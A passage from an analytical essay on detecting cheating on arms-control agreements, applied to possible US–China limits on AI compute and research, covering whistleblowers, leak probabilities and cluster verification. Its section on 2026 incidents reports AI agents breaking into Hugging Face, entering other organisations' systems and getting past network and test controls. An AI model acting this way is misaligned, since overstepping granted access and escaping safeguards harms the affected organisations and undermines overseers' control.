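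American satellite images had shown two camouflaged waste sites in North Korea. The IAEA asked to visit them, and North Korea refused. In April 1993 the agency's board found the country in non-compliance and referred it to the UN Security Council. The Council based its demand for compliance on that finding, not on American intelligence.

The case shows that foreign inspection can expose a violation in a country with no free press or independent legislature, but that it depends heavily on access. North Korea did not accept full inspections until seven years after it joined the treaty, and by then the extractions had taken place.

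Peh and Park cannot say how often inspectors succeed, because they studied one state that was already known to have cheated. Other cases are less encouraging. Inspectors missed Iraq's programme before the 1991 Gulf War. An Iranian opposition group, not the IAEA, revealed the Natanz and Arak sites in 2002, though the agency then confirmed them. Some analysts suspect that a foreign intelligence service gave the group its information, which would make it hard to say whether domestic or foreign sources exposed Iran.

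Inspectors themselves found uranium particles in samples from the Syrian site that Israel had bombed, and traces of highly enriched uranium in Egypt. Egypt is an autocracy on good terms with the United States, so American intelligence agencies might have been less eager to expose it, but the traces did not establish that Egypt had a weapons programme.

### When exposure makes cheating spread

A government that detects a violation does not always reveal it. The political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson argued in 2018 that publicizing a violation can weaken an agreement as well as strengthen it. In what they call the threat mechanism, a state that learns of a rival's forbidden weapon may want one for its own defence. In the pessimism mechanism, a state that learns others are cheating concludes that the rule is weaker than it seemed and that breaking it will bring less disgrace.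 In the decision rule, the threat mechanism raises G, the gain from cheating, and the pessimism mechanism lowers C, the penalty for being caught.

Their model has three states. The first may cheat, and the second, an enforcer such as the United States, can see whether it does. The third cannot see this and must decide whether to cheat too. The enforcer can publicise a violation and threaten punishment, or keep quiet. If the threat would make the violator stop, the enforcer does best to go public, because the third state will then see both the breach and its correction. Going public is also better if the third state would behave the same way whatever it learned. The enforcer hides the violation only if the violator will not stop and the news would lead the third state to cheat.

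Carnegie and Carson tested this on secret nuclear programmes from the late 1960s onwards, using declassified American documents to establish what officials believed at the time. They found that the United States concealed what it knew in the five cases where the model predicted concealment: India, Iraq before 1990, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa. It disclosed what it knew in the other cases, including Brazil, Libya and South Korea. American officials thought they could not reverse Israel's programme and feared that Arab states would respond to a known Israeli bomb by seeking weapons or Soviet protection. In 1969 President Nixon and Golda Meir, the Israeli prime minister, reached an understanding that kept the programme secret.

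The results concern nuclear programmes in general more than treaty violations. Of the five states whose programmes the US government concealed, only Iraq belonged to the NPT at the time. The five included democracies and dictatorships. Carnegie and Carson counted private warnings to other governments as publicity, so some of the "publicised" programmes were unknown to the public.

The documents are good evidence of why American officials kept quiet, but they cannot show that disclosure would have caused cheating to spread. India's public test in 1974 gave Pakistan a stronger reason to pursue a bomb but also led to tighter export controls.

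Once states know that an enforcer sometimes hides violations, they are no longer reassured when it reports none, and they may suspect breaches that never happened. An international inspectorate with less freedom to withhold its findings could reduce this problem. Transparency therefore seems most likely to help when exposing a violation leads to its correction. If the violator keeps its weapon and goes unpunished, other states may mainly learn from the publicity that cheating works.

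The bias in the public record could also reverse if foreign governments stay silent about some of the violations they detect. If they publicise only half, the chance that the public learns of a violation from them falls from 60% to 30% for the closed rival and from 10% to 5% for the open ally. The total chance of public exposure becomes 37% for the closed rival and about 53% for the open ally, so democracies again look worse than they are. But a government that stays silent in public may still punish the violator in private, so the public record can understate the risk a cheater faces.

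### Data that would correct the bias

One way to estimate how many violations remain hidden is to compare two lists of known violations. Suppose journalists have exposed 10 violations and intelligence services have found 12, with six on both lists. The journalists found half of the violations known to the intelligence services. If they also found half of all violations, the total is 20. The two lists contain 16 different violations, so about four remain unknown.

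Biologists use this method to count animals, but it works only if the two searches are independent. If intelligence services often learn of breaches from the press, the lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low. Researchers would also need separate estimates for democracies and autocracies, and there are probably too few known violations for that.

Random inspections would give better data because the choice of sites would not depend on suspicion. If inspectors visited 100 randomly chosen laboratories in each group of states and recorded every result, including the clean ones, researchers could compare the groups directly. But this would measure violations only at sites inspectors knew about, and no arms control treaty gives inspectors the right to visit any site they choose in any state.

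Archives offer the best chance of checking past cases. Some violations came to light only when a regime collapsed or changed. Romania's new government told the IAEA in 1992 that scientists under the communist dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu had secretly separated a little plutonium. American forces captured thousands of hours of Saddam Hussein's recorded meetings in 2003. Such records can show what a government did and how much foreign intelligence services missed, so researchers could estimate d instead of assuming it.

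Archival evidence is uneven too. Dictatorships that fall may lose control of their files all at once, whereas established democracies decide what to release. The United States automatically declassifies many records after 25 years but exempts information that could help someone make weapons of mass destruction, where a hidden breach would be most serious. Russia has kept the files of its military biological laboratories closed. A study that relied on opened archives could therefore find more cheating by fallen autocracies than by existing states, whether democratic or autocratic.

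Researchers could reduce this problem by choosing cases before they open the files. They would need to search the archives of fallen regimes with good reputations as well as those of suspected violators, and get similar access to old defence records in democracies. They should also record three dates for each breach: when it began, when another government first detected it, and when the public learned of it. These dates would let them measure how long detection took and how long governments then withheld what they knew.

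## What insiders can reveal about American and Chinese AI development

No treaty yet limits a country's AI research or the computing power it may use for AI, so there are no violations to count. But many of the people who would know about a future violation already work in American and Chinese laboratories. Researchers can compare what these people can say now, whom they can tell, and what they risk by speaking.

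### Firms that hide and governments that hide

A firm can hide its work from its own government or help that government hide work. Suppose an agreement caps the computing power anyone may use to train a model. If a company secretly exceeds the cap, its government has failed to enforce the agreement but has not cheated. If a ministry orders the same training run and the company keeps quiet, the state is cheating, as Weimar Germany did with the help of Krupp and Junkers.

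Neither government sees everything its firms do. In the United States, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company and major customer of the chipmaker Nvidia, for suspected smuggling of restricted chips. In China, the internet regulator was investigating the AI companies DeepSeek and Moonshot in September 2026. The regulator suspected them of improperly passing on users' queries in a matter involving Claude, an American model, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of foreign press reports.

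Reporting rules can help a government learn what its firms are doing, but if the reports stay private, they do little to help anyone else find out whether the government itself is violating an agreement. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) observes that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly favour private disclosure.

### American companies, contracts and Congress

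Private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build the most capable American models and treat much of their research as a trade secret. Freedom of information law applies to federal agencies, not companies, and it exempts trade secrets that agencies hold. Reporters therefore rely heavily on staff willing to talk. A 2016 law protects employees who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report suspected lawbreaking, but not those who give it to a newspaper.

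Some of these companies also work for the armed forces. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, flagged the industry's move into military work as an emerging risk.

Employees have exposed military work when it was not too tightly classified. In 2018 Google staff objected to a Pentagon contract for software to analyse drone footage, and the press learned of it. About 4,000 employees signed a petition, and in June Google said it would not renew the contract.

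Classified work is harder to expose, even with a free press. After the attacks of September 2001, the National Security Agency (NSA) began to collect some Americans' international calls and emails without warrants, with help from telephone companies. The New York Times revealed this in December 2005, after holding the story for about a year at the administration's request. In 2006 Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician, disclosed documents about a secret NSA room in one of the company's San Francisco buildings. In 2008 Congress gave the companies immunity from lawsuits over their help.

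The defence secretary can waive the usual reports to Congress on the most sensitive military programmes and inform only the chairs and senior minority members of the committees that oversee defence. A covert AI programme could therefore satisfy the reporting rules while almost no legislators knew about it.

Congress may soon investigate more than it did in 2025, a year for which V-Dem gave its investigations a low rating. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026 and take control in January 2027, and Lau and colleagues list AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents among the subjects Democrats plan to investigate. Republicans have also released information that embarrassed the administration. On 19 November the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee published records showing that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 American chips for Chinese buyers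 by May, although none had shipped by then.

The next day President Trump ordered federal contractors and subcontractors to consult the White House before answering Congress. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump orders federal contractors to check with White House before responding* (2026), companies must withhold any communications that the White House considers privileged, or risk losing their contracts. Defense Daily's *Trump Directs Federal Contractors To Work With White House* quotes the order's requirement that they "abide by any instructions" not to share privileged information.

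This could make a covert AI violation easier to hide. If a committee asked a company whether it was doing banned work for the Pentagon, the company would first have to alert the administration that had ordered the work. The White House says it is protecting executive privilege from congressional overreach, and presidents of both parties have used that privilege to resist inquiries. The privilege is far from absolute, but a court dispute over it could outlast the secret programme.

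### Protection for American whistleblowers

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) argues that the law gave him little protection. It also describes how, in June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, but the dangers that worried them were not yet illegal.

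A binding AI limit would partly solve this problem. If Congress wrote the limit into domestic law, an employee who reported a breach would be reporting illegal conduct. If the limit were only a political agreement, like the Iran nuclear deal, the employee might still have to show that the work was dangerous.

Existing protection is patchy:

- **Federal employees.** The Whistleblower Protection Act covers those who report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but it does not cover staff at private companies.
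- **Defence contractors.** Another federal law protects their employees when they report certain wrongdoing to Congress or an inspector general, but exempts work for the intelligence agencies.
- **California.** The state's AI safety law, SB 53, protects employees who disclose catastrophic risks, which Sayidali and colleagues summarise as more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, found that late amendments had narrowed the group of workers it covers.

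SB 53's whistleblower protections would be poorly suited to an AI limit based on computing power. A training run slightly above the cap would harm nobody at first, so an engineer who revealed it could struggle to show that the risk was catastrophic.

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a bipartisan U.S. Senate bill, would fill part of the gap by protecting disclosures of substantial and specific dangers, as well as of breaches of federal law. According to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), it would cover current and former employees and independent contractors. Senator Chuck Grassley, its main sponsor, tried to pass it without a formal vote in late September 2026, but it was still pending in November. He and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

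The separate FRONTIER Act would make developers of the most capable models report safety incidents and submit to outside review, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). It too was still before Congress at the end of November.

Legal protection may not be enough to make people talk. OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company gave an unrelated reason, which she disputes. Sayidali and colleagues point out that hardly anyone can prove retaliation in such a case, and that other employees will notice. None of these laws would protect an employee who gave classified information to a newspaper, which is how the public learned of the NSA's programme.

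### Chinese companies, laboratories and secrecy law

Private companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai also build many of China's best-known models. State laboratories such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory develop AI too, and the armed forces have their own research bodies, including the National University of Defense Technology. The Communist Party's constitution requires a party branch in any workplace, including a private company, with at least three party members. These branches may help the leadership learn what a firm is doing, but they do not inform the public.

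Chinese law also makes it hard for firms to refuse to help the state or to disclose that they have helped. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to assist intelligence work and to keep what they learn of it secret. People who handle state secrets need approval to travel abroad and face restrictions after they leave their jobs. Courts can punish passing state secrets to foreigners with life in prison or, in the gravest cases, death.

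American law can also force companies to help the government in secret. The FBI, for example, can demand certain customer records and forbid the company to disclose this. But American companies can challenge such orders in court, and sometimes do so publicly. In 2016 Apple refused to write software to help the FBI unlock an attacker's phone and explained why in an open letter to customers. Chinese companies are much less able to fight the security services in public.

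China's rules on reporting flaws and accidents keep officials better informed than the public. Colville writes in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that since 2025 companies have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not to the public. Z.ai published a list of software flaws that one of its models had found, then removed the list and said it would publish future findings through state databases. In 2021 the industry ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud division, which, before telling the ministry, had reported a serious flaw to the American foundation that maintained the affected software. Many Chinese laboratories also have no whistleblower policy.

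China encourages some insiders to speak, for example by rewarding people who report serious breaches of food and drug safety to regulators. Such a system could expose a company hiding work from the state, but it gives employees nowhere to report a violation that the state ordered.

China also has few independent bodies that could investigate such a violation. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that China's counterpart to the American and British AI safety institutes mainly represented the country abroad and did not appear to be set up to test models itself. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* reports that independent AI safety work in China has almost no funding and that the law requires charities to operate under the party's leadership.

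### Travel limits and defectors

The Chinese government has made it harder for some AI specialists to leave the country. According to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, officials now require certain founders, researchers and executives at private firms, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before going abroad. In September 2026, InternetUA relayed a Bloomberg report that some executives in AI and chipmaking must also get approval for trips by their spouses and children. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources, and it is unclear how many people the rules affect.

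The government apparently imposed these rules to keep technology and talent in China, but they would also help to hide a covert violation. Insiders can disclose a violation most safely once they and their families are in another country. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed an institute in the Soviet biological weapons programme, defected to Britain during a trip to Paris in 1989 and revealed how large the programme was. If Moscow had refused him permission to travel, Western governments might have had to wait longer for an inside account.

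Foreigners can still learn a good deal about Chinese AI from research papers, job advertisements and public procurement notices, including some from the armed forces. These sources reveal more about what China wants to buy or publish than about any programme it wants to hide.

### What open models reveal

Chinese companies publish much more of their technology than most of their American rivals. On 16 July 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, which means anyone can download its trained parameters and run, test and modify the model. The next day, President Xi Jinping told an AI conference in Shanghai to encourage open-source development, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026).

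Chinese critics therefore argue that the secrecy problem lies in America. In 2026 the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank linked to the Ministry of State Security, complained that closed American laboratories disclose too little. NDTV's *Explained* reports that Chen Yixin, the state security minister, called advanced American models a possible threat to China's critical infrastructure. Chinese developers add that security teams can inspect an open model and use it for defence. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face analysed the intrusion with a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai because more restricted American models were less useful.

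The criticism is partly justified. An outsider can examine Kimi K3 without Moonshot's permission, but can use the most advanced closed American models only on their owners' terms. China also has a strategic reason to make the argument, because open models spread its technology abroad.

But publishing a model does not reveal everything about how a company made it, or whether the company has a more capable one it has not released. Under a limit on computing power, other states would want to know about the training run. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, which summarises an index of what AI companies disclose, found that publishing a model did not guarantee transparency. Ten companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI, disclosed no key information about their environmental impact, such as their energy use, which would help outsiders estimate how much computing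 they had done.

China could also become less open. In the Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, the analyst Kendra Schaefer argues that a major security incident could change Beijing's approach to open models. She thinks China's conduct over COVID-19 suggests that it would become more closed rather than share what had happened. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about the new illness.

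### The AI incidents of 2026

A series of accidents offers a limited test of how open the American and Chinese systems are. In 2026 American companies disclosed that AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, had broken out of tests or entered other organisations' computers. The dates in the table come from OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 and from coverage by Fortune, the Anadolu Agency and the Press Trust of India.

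| Event | When it happened | First public disclosure | Lag | Who disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 16 July | 3–5 days | Hugging Face |
| Anthropic models entered three organisations' systems during tests | From April | 30 July | Up to four months | Anthropic |
| An OpenAI agent got past a network restriction during training | 20 September | By 25 September | Up to 5 days | OpenAI |

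None of these incidents violated a treaty, and no government is known to have ordered or hidden them. They show that American companies sometimes publish embarrassing information even though no general federal law requires it. OpenAI also let outside researchers examine the July attack, and the researchers published their findings on 26 August.

The incidents are weaker evidence about insiders, because no employee, journalist or member of Congress was the first to disclose any of the three. The victim of the Hugging Face attack gave the first public account of it, and OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own agents until 20 July. The companies themselves disclosed the other two incidents. An accident that harms another company is also hard to keep secret, because the victim can report it, whereas a forbidden training run may have no victim.

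Comparable Chinese disclosures are hard to find. Colville looked through Chinese laboratories' technical papers and found accounts of agents misbehaving inside the laboratories' own systems, but none of an agent escaping a properly secured test or causing an incident in someone else's systems. However, NDTV reports that a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, got past the controls on a test at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The institute ran the test, so outsiders did not have to rely on Moonshot to learn what had happened.

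Chinese laboratories may have had fewer serious incidents, run fewer tests that would detect them, or kept them quiet. The lack of disclosures does not show which. If they had three incidents like the American ones and disclosed each with a probability of 50%, there would still be about a one in eight chance that they disclosed none.

Chinese companies as a group don't look uniquely bad on safety either. The Future of Life Institute gave failing grades to three companies: xAI (United States), DeepSeek (China) and Mistral (Europe). A more important difference for a treaty is how much a company risks by speaking when its government wants silence. An American company could lose contracts but could go to court and the press, while a Chinese company would have much more to fear.

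### How likely is a leak?

If N people know about a secret programme, each has a probability q of disclosing it in a given year, and the programme lasts T years, the chance that at least one person discloses it is

1 − (1 − q)^(NT).

The table gives this chance over two years, at illustrative rates of one disclosure a year per 1,000 insiders and one per 10,000.

| Insiders | q = 0.1% | q = 0.01% |
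|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 86% | 18% |
| 200 | 33% | 4% |
| 50 | 10% | 1% |
| 10 | 2% | 0.2% |

A secret that 1,000 people share will probably come out at the higher rate and probably last at the lower one. To keep the chance of a leak within two years below 50%, a government could tell up to about 350 people at the higher rate and about 3,500 at the lower.

Nobody has measured q for AI researchers, but past programmes give a rough idea of what is plausible. The New York Times relied on nearly a dozen officials when it revealed the NSA's warrantless surveillance programme in 2005, and the NSA had cleared about 3,000 people for the programme by early 2007. Suppose an average of 1,000 people knew about it during its first four years. Then q was about 0.25% if ten of them talked independently, or about 0.025% if one talked and the rest only confirmed the story. The average for all secret American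 programmes is probably lower, because this estimate is based on one that leaked.

The Soviet biological weapons programme suggests a much lower rate. If an average of 20,000 people worked on it between 1975 and Pasechnik's defection in 1989, there was one major disclosure in about 280,000 person-years, or a rate of 0.0004% per person per year. Many of them knew only their own part of the programme. If one in ten understood its purpose, the rate was 0.004%, and 1,000 such insiders would have had about a 7% chance of exposing the programme over two years.

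China today is more open to the world than the Soviet Union was. Many of its AI researchers have studied or worked abroad, and private companies compete for them. Chinese insiders may therefore reveal information more often than Soviet insiders did, though travel limits and harsh secrecy laws should keep the rate below the American one.

The formula assumes that insiders decide independently, but they do not. Colleagues share opinions, bosses and fears, and one prosecution can deter a whole office from talking. Suppose that a programme is equally likely to have a discontented staff, with q at 0.19%, or a loyal one, with q at 0.01%. The average q is still 0.1%, but the chance that at least one of 1,000 people talks within two years falls from 86% to about 58%. Even a large staff may not produce a leak if its members are loyal.

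A disclosure also has to reach someone who believes it and can act on it. The formula therefore gives the chance that somebody talks, which is higher than the chance that other states detect the violation.

### What automated research would change

Laboratories in both countries already use AI systems to write code and run experiments. If these systems take over most of the work, a secret project that now needs 1,000 people might need only 50. At the higher rate in the table, the chance of a leak over two years would drop from 86% to 10%.

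If American insiders are more willing to talk than Chinese ones, the United States would lose more transparency than China as automation reduced the number of insiders. The gap between the two leak rates in the table shrinks from 68 percentage points with 1,000 insiders to nine with 50. At that size, the American project would still be about ten times as likely to leak as the Chinese one, but both governments could reasonably expect to keep the secret. An AI limit that relied on American leaks to reassure China would therefore become less reliable as research became more automated.

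Chinese laboratories may also have fewer insiders who could reveal what they are doing. DeepSeek's 2025 paper on its R1 model lists about 200 authors, whereas the largest American AI companies employ thousands of people. Many of those employees, however, would not know about any given project.

Automation could reduce the other terms in the formula too. If it shortened the project from two years to six months, 50 insiders would have about a 2.5% chance of exposing it, even at the higher rate. A government that needs only 50 people can also choose the most loyal, pay them well and watch them closely. Each would know that investigators of a leak would have few other suspects.

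Automation would not always keep a project secret. In a small team, each person may understand the whole project, so a single leak would reveal more. Automated research also tends to leave detailed records of instructions and results, which one person could copy. People whom automation replaces could still disclose earlier work. If 950 of the 1,000 people on a project left after its first year, they could reveal what it had done until then, although they would know little about later work. Automation protects a project's secrets most if the project needs few people from the beginning.

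Builders, electricity companies and chip suppliers would also remain as sources. They might know that a large data centre exists but not what runs inside it, so they would be more useful to inspectors who can check the machines than to a newspaper.

An AI system might itself disclose a violation. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that one of its models had sometimes tried to contact outsiders about apparent wrongdoing in artificial tests that gave it unusual freedom to act. A government running a covert programme could train its systems not to do this or cut them off from outside networks, so other states could not rely on such disclosures.

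Outside auditors could replace some of the lost insiders. According to Lau and colleagues, a revised version of the FRONTIER Act would add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. If 50 insiders together have a 10% chance of exposing a project over two years, and auditors have an independent 20% chance of finding and reporting it each year, the chance that somebody reports it within two years is about 42%.

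The auditors would need to be free to report to Congress, the public or the other parties to the agreement. Auditors who could report only to the administration might catch a company hiding work from the government, but they could not expose a government that had ordered the concealment. In China, regulators and party branches inside the firms could do some of the auditors' work, but they answer to the leadership that would have authorised the violation.

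## Which states would be likeliest to cheat on AI limits

The United States and China have agreed to discuss the risks of AI, but they have not accepted any written limits on it. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, President Trump and President Xi Jinping set up a dialogue on AI and promised a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026, quoting the White House). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng lead the talks. The next round was due on 27 November, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News.

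The incident channel was still not working in mid-November, and senior officials mostly contacted each other directly, according to Reuters reporting cited in VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). It was also unclear what counted as an incident. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether the term would cover a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash. Until the two governments agree on a definition, neither can easily accuse the other of failing to report an incident.

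### An unwritten promise about military decisions

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent announced a further understanding, but his wording changed within a single interview. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He also said that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved. A rule about any military decision would cover a drone's choice of target, whereas one about launching major operations would let machines choose every target once a general had ordered the attack.

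VOA later reported that no written statement released after the talks included the promise. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi says AI must always remain under human control, a broader statement that does not specify which decisions a person must make. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), which Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued on the day of the meeting, covers UN reform, fuel supplies, the legal immunity of officials and nuclear war, but not AI.

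Compliance with this promise is hard to judge because the two leaders have not publicly said what it requires or forbids. Since 1980, American warships have carried Phalanx, a gun that can detect and shoot at incoming missiles by itself. The United States presumably did not mean to give it up, but Bessent's broadest wording would forbid its automatic mode. The public also does not know when the promise took effect, and neither side has announced any right to inspect the other.

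Each government already has a definition under which it could build highly autonomous weapons and honestly claim to be keeping the promise. A Pentagon directive of 2023 required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not mean that a person must approve every strike. In 2018 China told other governments that it wanted to ban only autonomous weapons that met several criteria, one of which was that nobody could switch them off once they had started. A weapon with an off switch would fall outside that ban.

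Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. A person who approved each recommendation within seconds would still be "involved". Liao said China's armed forces want AI to speed up their decisions. The United States has similar ambitions, and in September its defence secretary announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. Neither policy clearly breaks the promise.

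Presidents Biden and Xi set a narrower precedent in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That commitment, which the White House published, is easier to interpret because it concerns one kind of decision, but it also included no way to check compliance.

A treaty with firmer limits does not seem likely soon. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", The Straits Times reports. Any forecast of cheating therefore has to be based on limits researchers have proposed.

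### Why closed states might cheat more

Private companies own many of the chips and employ many of the researchers that a secret AI programme would need, so a government that wants to cheat will usually have to tell some companies. The Chinese government could do this with less risk of exposure than the American one, given its control over companies and their staff.

Cheating on AI limits is also unusually easy to disguise as civilian work. AI laboratories already have a real civilian purpose, and many of their engineers could work on a forbidden model believing it was an ordinary product. The Soviet Union, by contrast, had to give its biological weapons laboratories a civilian purpose that was mostly false.

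Suspicion could make a closed state more tempted to cheat. If its rivals will doubt its word whatever it does, it gets less credit for complying and has less reputation to lose by cheating.

These arguments show that a closed state would find cheating easier, not that it would want to cheat. The Soviet Union had much the same control over insiders whether it was complying with the missile limits or violating the Biological Weapons Convention.

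### Why any state with a strong motive might cheat

The opposing answer focuses on how much a state could gain by cheating. After the Shenzhen meeting, Trump told reporters, "Whoever wins SI wins," according to *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026). A leader who believed this would put G, the gain from undetected cheating, far above the penalties other states could impose. If G is 90 and C is 10, then under the decision rule only a detection probability above 90% will deter him. A free press and an active legislature would then make little difference if they raised that probability from 20% to 40%.

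An American president with such a motive could give the work to a classified programme known to only a few members of Congress, or rely on a security exemption. The European Union's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI leaves out national defence and lets its members exempt activities that protect national security. If a future AI limit had similar exemptions, a government could lawfully move some otherwise forbidden work to its intelligence agencies. It would be cheating only if it used the exemption to hide work the exemption did not cover, and outsiders would struggle to prove that.

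A government could also evade a cap on training by interpreting it narrowly. It could divide one large training run into several, or argue that further training of an existing model does not count. It could even train a forbidden model and call this research into what an enemy might build. The United States similarly defended its model of a Soviet germ bomblet.

American presidents have usually left treaties openly when they wanted a forbidden weapon, which weakens this case. But withdrawal is less attractive in a race where a few months could matter, because giving six months' notice would prompt the rival to start work too.

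Both answers could be right, but about different limits. The ability to silence people is most useful to a cheating state when only people could reveal the violation. If the violation is unlikely to be discovered at all, that is when a strong motive to cheat matters most.

### Vaynman and Volpe on dual-use technology

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why some technologies with civilian uses are harder to limit than others. One factor is how easily outsiders can distinguish military from civilian use. If the two look alike, inspectors have to examine the technology closely to catch a cheater. The other is integration, meaning how widely the technology is spread through the armed forces and the civilian economy. If it is widespread, close inspection exposes many secrets unrelated to the treaty. Agreements are hardest to reach when military and civilian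 uses look alike and the technology is widespread.

The same chips can train AI for a targeting system or a shopping assistant, and the same company may sell AI to banks and to an army. Inspectors looking for a forbidden model could therefore learn a company's trade secrets and the armed forces' plans.

Vaynman and Volpe explain why states fail to agree, not which of them cheat. But their theory implies that if governments protect their secrets by accepting only light inspection, any of them can disguise a violation as civilian activity, whatever its regime type. How easily they can do this depends on what the agreement limits.

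### Large computing clusters

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues, most of whom work at the American research organisation RAND, set out a detailed scheme for checking clusters of thousands of advanced chips that run for several months. They assume that a state may be determined to hide a violation. Inspectors would have to confirm that each country used its declared chips as it claimed, and that it had no undeclared data centres or large scattered collections of chips.

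The scheme has six largely independent layers. Three use equipment. Security features inside the chips could record what the chips did, taps on the network could read the data passing between them, and sensors could measure a data centre's power use so that inspectors could compare it with the declared work. The other layers are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Ideally, inspectors would learn from the equipment only whether the state was complying. That would remove much of the difficulty Vaynman and Volpe describe.

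Baker and colleagues acknowledge that governments may not trust the chips' suppliers, that engineers have yet to build or test much of the equipment, and that a state could probably evade it until research advances. Whistleblower programmes could start much sooner, but their effect depends on how many accomplices a violator has and how loyal they are. Baker and colleagues' working paper has not had formal peer review.

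The layers that could start soonest rely on people, whom a closed state can silence, while the equipment that would work in any political system is the least ready. Regime type would therefore matter more for an agreement signed next year than for one signed after years of testing. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by Ben Harack, Robert Trager and colleagues, concludes that states could verify many AI agreements without speculative technical advances, though they would need to prepare.

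The size of the forbidden cluster matters as much as the equipment. Three thousand of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips draw about 4 megawatts with cooling, and the largest clusters draw hundreds. Satellite images can show the buildings, substations and cooling plant for a big new site, but a smaller cluster could fit inside an existing data centre or military base.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose much lower limits. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, which believes that AI far more capable than people could cause human extinction. Their draft would have the United States and China lead a coalition with these rules:

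- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek's R1 model took about four times that.
- A developer needs approval and monitoring for a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations.
- Nobody may keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s together outside a monitored site. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025.

If an H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, while 80 would need about one year. Those 80 chips would fit in one room and draw about 110 kilowatts, roughly as much as 90 American homes. Three thousand chips running for three months, near the lower end of what Baker and colleagues consider, would perform about ten times as many operations. A state could therefore break MIRI's limit while leaving far smaller physical traces than a run of that size would.

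Scher and colleagues would make this harder by locating existing chips and tracking new ones from the factory. The count would have to be extremely accurate. If a country had a million chips and its records covered 99.9% of them, the thousand unrecorded chips would be enough for twelve clusters of 80.

American investigators suspect Megaspeed of smuggling chips, and smuggling would leave gaps in a count based on American exports. Such a count would also miss the chips China makes itself. Chinese companies have also been able to rent advanced chips remotely, which the Commerce Department moved to restrict in November 2026, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. A government could use such rentals to violate the limits from another country, much as the Weimar army trained its pilots in the Soviet Union.

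The draft's supporters admit that the United States would give up its lead, that verification could leak sensitive information, and that the controls could create openings for authoritarian rule. They also accept that new ways of developing AI could make the agreement less effective and that governments do not yet have the political will to sign it.

A state's regime type should therefore make little difference to whether others discover a very large new cluster. It matters more to whether they can find a small cluster or learn what ran on the chips, because more of that evidence comes from operators, suppliers and record keepers.

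### Restricted research

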